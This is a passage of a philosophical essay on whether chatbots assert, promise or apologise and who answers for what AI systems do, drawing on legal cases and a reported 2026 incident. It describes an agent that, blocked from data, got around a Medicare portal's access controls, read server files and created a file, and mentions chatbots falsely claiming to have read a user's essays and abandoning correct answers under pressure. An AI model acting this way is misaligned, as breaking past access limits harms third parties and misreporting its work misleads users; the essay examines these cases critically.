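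Their better argument is about how we criticise chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to have read every word, and quoted lines she had never written. We want to call these claims false, but a claim must have meaning to be false. Mallory (2023) holds in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless and have meaning only in a kind of make-believe. This implies that ChatGPT's claim to have read the essays was not literally false, which is hard to accept.

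Even if Green is right, very little follows about agency. He deliberately takes no position on whether language models understand language or perform illocutionary acts. The word "act" in "phatic act" can also mislead, because a program that turns weather data into a written forecast by following grammatical rules would seem to meet his condition, and few people would conclude that it acts in the sense that a librarian does. So when a chatbot produces "The library closes at nine", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is false if the library closes at eight, but we still don't know whether anyone has told the visitor anything.

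### Intending to be believed

Someone who says "The library closes at nine" to test a microphone asserts nothing, although she understands the words. Many philosophers think this is because she lacks the right state of mind. On their view, a speaker asserts something only if she is able to believe or disbelieve it and intends to convey it. She doesn't have to believe it, since liars make assertions too.

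Paul Grice's account from 1957 requires three intentions. The librarian intends the visitor to believe that the library closes at nine. She also intends him to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because he recognises it. If she had merely left the staff rota where he would see it, he might have learned the closing time, but she would not have told him.

Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have such intentions. Developers train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that estimates how highly people would rate a reply. The reward model scores texts, not the claims they make, and might favour certain words. A chatbot could then learn to begin with "Yes" even when it was about to contradict the user. The scores also reflect what past raters liked, whereas on Grice's account a speaker wants to change the mind of a particular listener.

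These points about training don't settle what a trained system is like. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet they came to have other intentions, such as telling each other that rain was coming. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, look at evidence from inside the models. In two models of the LLaMA family, Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true. Todd and colleagues found internal states that represented tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and could start or interrupt a task by altering them. The first result resembles part of what beliefs do, and the second part of what intentions do. But like the behavioural tests for intention, neither result shows that a model wants a listener to recognise what it is trying to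 convey.

A speaker who meets Grice's conditions has to think about other people's thoughts, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that theory of mind is itself a theory about causes, and that language models lack it because they can't learn or understand causal relations. He draws on the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causal inference. Tiehen's claim about causal learning is doubtful for systems trained by reinforcement, which can do more than read about causes. A system that sends commands to a practice database and learns from the results is making changes and registering what follows, which is how people often find out what causes what.

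Williams and Bayne accepted in 2024 that models were unreliable at reasoning about other minds. But they pointed out that children under three arguably can't do what Grice requires either, and that even adults often manage with simpler methods.

### Being answerable for what one says

Other accounts of assertion focus on what a speaker owes her listeners. When the librarian tells the visitor that the library closes at nine, she commits herself to that being true. If he finds the doors locked at half past eight, he can complain, ask her why she thought it closed at nine, and be slower to believe her next time.

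Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements of this kind. The first is that a system's outputs must have a descriptive function, so that being true or informative is part of what they are for. A model that has only learned to continue text fails this test, because its outputs merely have to be probable. A model with further training for correctness may pass. The second is that others must be able to sanction the system for what it says. As Williams and Bayne explain, this involves three conditions:

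1. Listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on people's ratings arguably makes it sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn think that current chatbots fail the third condition because they have no interests. To show that the first two conditions are not enough, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. It seems wrong to say that people who press the button are sanctioning the thermometer, or that it asserts anything.

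A chatbot might therefore count as an agent on Butlin's own theory because of how it learned, but still be unable to make an assertion.

One objection is that some human speakers have nothing to lose. A dying man who names his killer won't suffer if people later stop believing him, but he has surely asserted something. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that he is still the kind of being others can sanction, even if they won't have the chance. A chatbot is different if nothing can ever be good or bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests, so their conclusion depends on whether software has interests.

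Reto Gubelmann reaches a broader conclusion in *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024). According to Williams and Bayne, he argues that language models lack both the intentions that speech acts require and interests of their own. If he is right, they can't promise or give orders either. But his argument is no stronger than the case against software having intentions and interests. By including "for now" in his title, he also leaves open the possibility that later systems might perform speech acts.

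Schlangen (2025) gave perhaps the simplest argument of this type in a keynote lecture. The argument is that assertion requires personhood and language models aren't persons, so they don't assert but only produce "loose talk". His slides also show how to reverse the argument: someone who is sure that language models assert can accept the first premise and conclude that language models are persons.

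### Partial assertion

Williams and Bayne think the case for chatbot assertion is also strong. Chatbots defend and explain their statements, and withdraw them when someone shows that they are wrong. They also seem to switch between stating facts and doing other things, such as joking or telling stories. We worry if a chatbot invents a closing time when answering a question, but not when writing a short story.

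Williams and Bayne treat assertion as a matter of degree. When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she replies "zoo!", it isn't clear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She only partly understands the words, knows little about other people's minds and has a rudimentary grasp of the rules of assertion. Williams and Bayne call this "proto-assertion", and they think chatbots do it too, though with different strengths. For example, a chatbot's statements fit the rules much better than a toddler's, but losing credibility may not matter to it at all. A thermometer doesn't qualify, since it can't defend its readings or do anything else with words.

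Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022) deny that something can be partly a speech act. They are right that it is odd to say someone has partly promised. But understanding and belief come in degrees, and children become answerable for what they say only gradually. The greater problem with "proto-assertion" is that it doesn't help the visitor at the locked door work out whether she can complain to anyone. This hardly matters with a toddler, because a parent can usually answer for what the child says.

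### Speaking for someone else

In 2013 Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to the speech of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She does the talking, but her father is responsible for what she asks. Perhaps a library that puts a chatbot on its website is in the father's position. If so, the library asserts that it closes at nine, and the chatbot is only its spokesperson. This would be what Himmelreich calls a proxy action. Green and Michel give a similar account of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines.

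The proposal works well when an organisation has clearly authorised the system. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, asks whether an e-mail offering someone a job is really a job offer when a language model may have written it. If the employer set up the system to send offers, it seems that it is. A form letter can commit a bank even though no employee wrote that copy, and a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a passenger.

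But suppose the visitor asks a general-purpose chatbot when the library closes. The library has nothing to do with the reply, and the company that runs the chatbot has probably never considered the question. Williams and Bayne conclude that in such cases no person or organisation is clearly the speaker.

They also repeat a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn, in which a chatbot is like either a person reading out someone else's script or a spokesperson who chooses her own words. The script reader is a mere conduit, and a chatbot seems to be more than that because it composes its own replies. The spokesperson herself makes assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can blame her if she gets it wrong. If the chatbot is like her, it has to meet the conditions for assertion that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

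*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) holds that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for them. This seems too strong if a chatbot is nearly always right about opening hours, since we also learn things from tree rings, which nobody is responsible for. But having evidence that the library closes at nine is different from having someone's word for it, because a visitor who was given someone's word can complain to that person if it was wrong.

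### Who owes what to the listener?

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the proxy view leaves a responsibility gap, a case in which it seems someone should answer for something, but no one fits that role. This gap is unusual because the obligations created by speech acts are "directed". If a neighbour promises to mow your lawn and doesn't, he owes an explanation to you, but not to everyone on the street. A negligent driver, by contrast, answers to society as well as to the person he injures.

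Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a home assistant that learns from its owner and comes with a warning that it will make mistakes at first. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology, and Alexa is only its proxy. But Alexa might also give her a film's Hong Kong start time when she is in Amsterdam, then promise to be more careful. Or she might ask it to turn on the oven at six and come home to cold food. In these cases, Amazon's technicians find no defect because the device is still learning, and nobody at Amazon could have predicted or controlled the particular mistake. Löhr concludes that Amazon is not answerable for it, but Alexa doesn't seem able to answer for it either.

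Amazon couldn't predict the mistake, but that doesn't seem enough to excuse the company. A library that hires a new clerk knows that he will make mistakes, though not which ones. If he tells a visitor the wrong closing time, the library owes her an apology. If the library put up a notice warning people not to rely on him, as Alexa's manual does about Alexa, a visitor who relied on him anyway would have less reason to complain.

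Löhr's argument is stronger when applied to the clerk's own apology. The clerk told the visitor the wrong time, so he should apologise too, and the library can't do this for him. When a chatbot gives the wrong time, an organisation may be able to apologise as the library would, but it isn't clear that anything can apologise as the clerk would.

Löhr thinks this leaves us with a dilemma: either chatbots don't speak, or we have to widen our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers the second option. If chatbots don't speak, he says, we have no way to describe what they do, because our only words for it are "state", "promise", "order" and the like.

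We can instead follow Green or Stone and Stojnić and say that a chatbot produces sentences with their ordinary meanings, leaving open whether it asserts or promises anything. Löhr concedes in a note that normative consequences may not be essential to speech acts such as promises. If so, a chatbot might make a promise that binds nobody, though such a promise would be of little use to the person who received it.

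If we widen responsibility so that correcting a chatbot, trusting it less or having engineers retrain it counts as holding it responsible, then Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer is responsible for its readings too. People treat the thermometer in much the same way.

Promising requires more than reliably doing what one said one would do. Suppose Alexa says it will order a product when it becomes available, stores the instruction and sends the order on the right day. An alarm clock can be just as dependable, but nobody thinks it has promised to ring. A person who makes a promise gives someone else the right to hold her to it, and owes that person an explanation or an apology if she breaks it. So something that can't apologise for breaking a promise can't fully take part in promising.

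### Apologising

Chatbots often seem to apologise. When a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost $130, Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that such replies are at most "rote apologies", like a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold.

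They compare these with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, which has twelve features. The person apologising says what happened, acknowledges the harm, and accepts responsibility for a wrong that really is hers. She identifies the moral principles she broke, which the victim must share. She addresses the victim directly and treats him as a moral agent. Her regret is unconditional, her intentions are sincere, and she feels emotions such as guilt and sorrow. She also commits to making amends and not repeating the wrong. Smith meant this as an ideal, so an apology can be genuine without having every feature.

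Copilot's reply falls well short. It asked what the topic had been, so it apologised without knowing what had gone wrong or whether the wrong answer was its own. Magnus and colleagues say that chatbots tend to apologise to anyone who complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. Stone and Stojnić describe a related tendency for chatbots to abandon correct answers when users challenge those answers, and attribute it partly to training on raters' preferences. ChatGPT eventually wrote to Guinzburg, "I owe you a full, honest response here," but then falsely implied that it had read some of her other essays.

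Better chatbots might avoid these faults, but Magnus and colleagues also have more basic objections. One is that someone who apologises must think of herself as the one who did wrong. A chatbot writes "I" because the people whose text it learned from did, and repeating their words doesn't give it thoughts about itself. It is also unclear what Copilot's "I" could refer to. If it refers to the model, it is apologising for something in a conversation it has no record of. If it refers to the current conversation, the user had not received any wrong answers in it.

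Another objection to chatbot apologies is that an apology repairs a relationship between two parties who can hold each other to account. The victim accepts it partly because the offender has committed herself to change. When Magnus and colleagues were writing, many chatbots retained nothing from one conversation to the next, so they could hardly keep such a commitment. Stored notes can help a chatbot keep it. But Magnus and colleagues argue that even if a chatbot did better after apologising, this would not show a change of heart.

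They also don't think that a chatbot's apology can be defended as make-believe. Pretending that a chatbot is asserting something can be useful, because a user may learn when the library closes. She usually learns nothing about the world by pretending that it is sorry. The exception would be a chatbot that apologised more profusely for worse mistakes and would not apologise when it had made none. Its apologies would be informative, but only in the way that a warning light is informative if it flashes faster as a fault gets worse.

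Feelings may matter less to an apology than Smith's list suggests. A company probably feels no guilt, but it can apologise, and people may take the apology seriously if the company admits the mistake, pays for the damage and changes how it works. Copilot offered to look up the correct information, but it had no money to give back and no control over how it would answer the next user. If the user is owed $130, a person or a company owes it.

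## Who is responsible for what software does?

A three-year-old who cancels a hotel booking by tapping a button on her mother's phone has acted, since she meant to press the button, but her mother won't blame her for the lost room. AbuMusab's *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents* gives infants and nonhuman animals as clear examples of agents that we don't normally hold morally responsible. Likewise, the tool-using system that cancelled the wrong booking could have acted without being to blame. We can also ask who is responsible without settling whether the system acted, because people are often held responsible for things they didn't do themselves. The mother might, for example, blame her husband for leaving the phone unlocked.

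### Control, knowledge and moral reasons

Most accounts of moral responsibility require that a person controlled what she did and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. Both conditions go back to Aristotle. Many philosophers add that she must be able to understand moral reasons and respond to them. The toddler controls her finger, but she doesn't know what the button does and couldn't yet understand why that matters to her mother.

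An incident in June 2026 gives us a real system to test. In an internal OpenAI evaluation, an agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Reports give the date as 18 or 19 June, probably because it was early on 19 June in Canberra but still 18 June in San Francisco.

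The agent had some control over what it did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the portal's blocks were telling it "no" and that it found a way around them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that responsibility requires more than this. The process that produces someone's behaviour must be able to respond to reasons for doing otherwise, and it must be the person's own. Engineers could test whether the agent responds to such reasons by repeating the evaluation with a notice that the server was off limits. Ownership is harder to test. Fischer and Ravizza think people acquire it by coming to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame. Training a model with rewards may change its behaviour much as praise and blame change a person's, but that doesn't show that the model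 has any view of itself.

It is less clear whether the agent knew it was doing something wrong. Someone who finds a door locked and climbs in through a window usually knows that she isn't supposed to be inside. The agent received the refusals as input and used them to choose its next step, so we could say it believed the ordinary route was closed, which is different from believing it had no right to enter. Many error messages mean only that a request was badly formed, and a program that treated every refusal as a technical problem would have behaved in much the same way.

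The requirement about moral reasons is the hardest for software to meet. A language model can explain why it is wrong to break into a health agency's server, but so can some psychopaths. Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are fully responsible, because a person may know what others call wrong without seeing it as a reason to stop. In Anthropic's security tests, one model stopped when it found that its target was real, as someone who cared about the target would have, but another model carried on.

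The agent in the Medicare incident also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. If a surgeon removed the part of a man's brain that restrained him, and the man then broke into an office, we would ask whether the surgeon was partly responsible.

### Accountability without responsibility

In their 2004 article, Floridi and Sanders proposed a way to evaluate what software does without blaming it. On their view, an agent is morally accountable for anything morally good or bad that it causes, but responsibility also requires the right intentions and other mental states. For example, a search-and-rescue dog isn't responsible for saving a lost hiker, because finding her is a game to the dog. It is still accountable, because it did save her and that was good. Floridi and Sanders therefore call the dog a moral agent, a broader use of the term than most philosophers accept.

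They also describe what we could do about an artificial agent that causes harm. Engineers could modify it, disconnect it from the network, or delete it without keeping a copy. These measures make sense whether or not the system has a mind, and engineers can take them before anyone has determined who is to blame.

"Accountable" probably isn't the right word for this. A company that withdraws a contaminated medicine removes a source of harm, but nobody says the medicine was accountable. When Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, wants an account of the break-in, it wants an explanation from someone who owes it one, and deleting the agent wouldn't provide that. The distinction is still useful because it lets us say the agent's behaviour was bad before we know whether anyone was at fault.

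Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, draws a similar distinction in a different place, between agents whose actions can be morally wrong and agents who can also be responsible for those actions. Suppose that Tommy destroys Marvin's house. We evaluate this differently depending on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. If Tommy is the wind, Marvin has merely been unlucky. If Tommy can do wrong but can't be responsible for it, then Tommy has wronged Marvin and there may be nobody for Marvin to blame, which would be a genuine responsibility gap.

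Semler argues that existing AI systems are in neither group, because they have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. They also lack moral understanding and don't respond to moral reasons. Floridi and Sanders allow for artificial moral agents by dropping the requirement of a mind, whereas Semler keeps that requirement but denies that a mind has to be conscious. Later systems could therefore qualify, though Semler thinks that without consciousness they couldn't play certain roles in a moral community.

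Semler also concludes that handing moral decisions to current systems is wrong, even if their outputs are accurate, because it turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. Suppose a hotel lets software decide which stranded guests get the last rooms. On Semler's view, the guests were owed a moral decision and nobody made one. One could reply that the manager made a moral decision when she chose to use the software, and that a guest with a sick child may care more about getting a room than about who decided it. But if the guest is turned away and asks why, the manager may have no reason to give except the software's output.

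### Chatbots as social agents

A chatbot may affect people's lives even if nobody can blame it for anything. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) discuss how AI systems affect friendships, marriages and workplaces. They argue that philosophers have made these effects harder to study by looking for a single threshold that separates agents from everything else. Like Dung, they think agency has several dimensions and comes in degrees.

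One example from Symons and Abumusab is CarynAI, a chatbot version of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, who marketed it as a "virtual girlfriend" for a dollar a minute. It had about 1,000 customers in May 2023. An ethicist might check whether the customers had consented and whether their data was safe. Symons and Abumusab say such a service could pass both checks and still damage the norms of dating and marriage, harming an institution rather than any particular customer.

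AbuMusab argues separately that being able to converse is enough to make something a social agent. To qualify, a chatbot must give coherent and relevant replies, cope with unexpected turns in the conversation, and keep this up for a reasonable time. AbuMusab suggests that succeeding about 70 per cent of the time might be enough. The chatbot must also understand what people imply. For example, if John asks Jane whether she is coming to the party and she replies that she has to babysit, she means that she isn't coming. In a study that AbuMusab cites, GPT-4 interpreted 84 per cent of such cases correctly, close to the human range of 86 to 92 per cent.

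AbuMusab states that a social agent need not be a moral agent, so on this view a chatbot could take part in social life and be no more to blame than a baby. But calling it an agent may affect whom people blame. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame can then shift from the company to the model. They also think it is a mistake to look for agency, even in degrees, inside an individual system, as Symons and Abumusab do. In their view, agency is something people attribute to one another in particular social settings, and it is inseparable from holding one another to account.

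This is a good warning about how companies might use the word "agent", but it doesn't show that their products aren't agents, since a company may have a financial interest in saying something true. People can also attribute agency wrongly, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did when they saw agents in moving triangles.

### Should people always take the blame?

A simple policy would be to hold a person or a company responsible for every harm. Somebody built the tool-using system, and somebody at the hotel connected it to the database. Neither could have predicted that it would cancel this particular booking, but they can still be responsible, just as a library is responsible when its new clerk gives a visitor the wrong closing time. Holding developers and their customers responsible also gives the people who can make the systems safer a reason to be careful.

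Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it is unfair to hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because the manufacturer may be unable to predict or control what it does. He called the result a responsibility gap. Löhr later made the same argument about Alexa. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmer may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target, that the officer who sent it out didn't choose the target, and that it makes no sense to punish the weapon.

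There is also a risk of blaming whoever is nearest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A user who has approved two hundred commands in an afternoon is in this position. The log will record that she approved the one that deleted the wrong file, although the system's designers could have guessed that nobody would read that many requests.

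Part of this dispute comes from treating blame and liability as the same thing. A legislature can require a company to pay for harm that nobody there could have foreseen, as many countries do for some defective products, but it can't make anyone deserve blame. So the law can always assign liability to someone, even though there may sometimes be nobody at fault. Before concluding that nobody is, we should look for ordinary carelessness, such as letting an agent without the usual safeguards use the open internet unsupervised.

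### What criminal lawyers mean by an act

American criminal law comes close to the Embodiment View. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have partly adopted, defines an act as "a bodily movement whether voluntary or involuntary". Under this definition the jerk of a knee is an act, though most philosophers would not call it one. A separate rule says that nobody is guilty of an offence unless her conduct includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something she was physically able to do. Reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep are not voluntary.

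The drafters wanted to prevent the state from punishing people for their thoughts, or for movements that no threat of punishment could deter, not to define action. Requiring a bodily movement was a convenient way to separate doing something from thinking about it, because in 1962 people had few ways to do harm without moving. The idea was also traditional. In 1881 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that an act was always a voluntary muscular contraction and nothing else, which sounds much like Davidson's view.

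American courts convict corporations of crimes, although corporations have no bodies. The Model Penal Code's definition of a person includes corporations "where relevant", and it attributes to them what people do on their behalf, which in Himmelreich's terms are proxy actions. For some offences, it is enough that an employee committed the crime while working for the company. For others, the board or a senior manager must have authorised the crime or recklessly tolerated it. A company can also be guilty of failing to do something the law specifically requires of companies. The Supreme Court had already accepted corporate criminal liability in 1909, when it upheld the New York Central railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that a manager had paid to sugar shippers, despite the railroad's objection that the fine would punish innocent shareholders.

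Software makes no bodily movements and isn't a person under the Code. Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that criminal law could nevertheless apply directly to AI systems. He thought they could easily satisfy the outward part of a crime, since a robot that controls its own arm can hit someone with it. This is a generous reading of the law, and it helps more with robots than with programs that only send commands. Hallevy also described ways to hold the people involved liable. He compared someone who uses an AI system to steal to someone who sends a child to steal, and said that a programmer may be liable for a crime that was a natural and probable consequence of her work. In a 2019 article, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered whether to punish AI systems but concluded that there were better alternatives, such as naming in advance a person who would be responsible for a system.

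Even if the law changed its definition of an act, it would still require a guilty mind, which is the harder problem. An engineer who starts an evaluation moves her fingers, but she doesn't intend to enter a Medicare server. If none of her colleagues intends it either, the law has no employee's intention to attribute to the company. Australia's Criminal Code has the same difficulty, even though it doesn't define conduct as bodily movement. Under the Code's basic hacking offence, a person who accesses restricted data without permission is guilty only if she intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised.

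### The airline's chatbot

Claims for compensation are often easier, because many don't require anyone to have intended harm. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. Its reply linked to a page that said the opposite. He bought his tickets, made the trip and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

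*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes Air Canada's core defence as the claim that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, a suggestion it found remarkable. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

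The tribunal found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot's answers were accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. He had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 dollars with interest and fees.

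Air Canada would probably have lost even if the tribunal had accepted that the chatbot was an agent. Employers are generally responsible for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work, so the airline would still have had to pay if a human clerk had given Moffatt the same advice. The tribunal therefore only had to decide whether the airline had been careless about what appeared on its website, not whether the chatbot asserted anything. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but lawyers often cite it.

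### Later rulings

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia court in May 2025, the radio host Mark Walters lost a defamation suit over a false statement by ChatGPT. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly reported that Walters was accused of embezzling money. The journalist soon realised that this was false and didn't publish it. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had been harmed. The court considered how a reader would understand the words and what the company had done, rather than whether ChatGPT was capable of asserting anything about Walters.

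In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued a chatbot's developer, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with the chatbot, which played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue, and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas in its output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

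GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the output because they had written the prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible, saying that the prompts were simple and that OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for how the models worked. The court did not consider whether the model itself could be responsible. The decision was still open to appeal.

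In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its users. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was using Comet to enter customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Her order treated the assistant's visits to Amazon as something Perplexity did. An appeals court then put the order on hold.

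### Principals, agents and tools

Lawyers have their own meaning of "agent". The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which summarises the common law, defines an agent as someone who, with another person's agreement, acts on her behalf and under her control, with the power to affect her legal position. The other person is called the principal. If a hotel authorises a clerk to sell rooms and he sells one at half price by mistake, the hotel will often have to honour the sale. The clerk owes the hotel loyalty, and an injured customer can sometimes sue him personally.

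Desai and Riedl discuss several legal scholars who want to apply at least part of this law to software. Jonathan Zittrain has urged lawyers to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense, and warned that a program asked to order dinner might order a thousand pizzas. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin admit that programs have no intentions. They want the law to treat programs as if they intended the foreseeable results of what they do, in order to decide when the people who use the programs are liable. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in 2011 that the law would eventually have to recognise sufficiently independent artificial agents as legal persons.

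Desai and Riedl think this reasoning rests on a mistaken premise. In law, an agent extends the principal's legal personality, whereas in computer science an agent is a tool that extends what a person can do. If courts made software a legal person, it might acquire rights and protections from liability, and it could become harder to hold the companies behind it accountable. Similarly, under a comment in the Restatement, computer programs can't be principals or agents and are merely instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways that nobody anticipated.

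The law can still give effect to what software does. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but that doesn't mean the program has agreed to anything. The parties to the contract are the people or companies using the programs.

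Sometimes a court has to determine what one of the parties was thinking. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a cryptocurrency case that Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, two programs had traded at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to cancel the trades as an obvious mistake, and its case depended on whether the other side had known about the mistake. The court looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the trading program. That was reasonable for a program that always followed its rules. It would be harder with a language model that negotiated the price itself, because its programmers might never have considered that price or that kind of deal.

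Desai and Riedl would rather limit what software can do. AI systems usually reach other companies through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that the other company's software will accept. A pizza chain can refuse orders above a certain size, and a hotel can require a confirmation code before it cancels a booking. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train AI systems to show the loyalty that human agents owe their principals. These precautions are sensible, but the Medicare incident shows their limits. The portal's reporting page was meant to accept only certain requests, and the agent found a way to make the server do other things.

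If precautions fail, companies can also accept the result. Desai and Riedl mention a businessman who used AI tools to run his online company. When the software quoted customers the wrong prices, he honoured them.

### After the Medicare breach

Whatever we say about the agent, people caused the delays in responding to the Medicare incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August 2026, after reviewing old evaluation and training runs. It sent a warning at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, to a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. According to Information Age, staff there noticed the e-mail almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

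The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his evidence to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October with an apology. Sam Altman, the company's head, had declined to appear. Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", but he did not suggest that the agent should be held responsible for it. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says that OpenAI waited to report the breach because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and he agrees that nobody might have discovered it if the company hadn't reported it.

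The committee asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers. Kwon replied that his colleagues had seen a technical problem and so had contacted technical staff, KBC reported in *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet, and that this had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. Unlike Copilot when it apologised, OpenAI knew what had gone wrong and could change how it ran its models.

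It was less clear whether anyone had committed a crime. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a taskforce would also consider whether existing law was suited to AI. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese didn't answer directly when a journalist asked in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the company will not face criminal penalties.

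On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government plans to introduce a law in 2027 and create a regulator that can impose significant penalties on AI companies. At the time of the breach, OpenAI could choose whether to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a duty to report breaches.

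One recommendation is to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". It would apply when a company has developed a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Britain and Australia already have offences of this kind for companies whose associates pay bribes. Such an offence would avoid the problem of the guilty mind, because prosecutors would not have to find an employee who intended the break-in.

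The government described the system inconsistently. Its media release called it "a rogue AI agent", which makes it sound like a disobedient employee. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded", which compares it to a gun. The proposed offence could apply under either description. A court would have to decide whether the model's conduct was harmful and what precautions a careful developer would have taken, such as restricting or monitoring its internet use.
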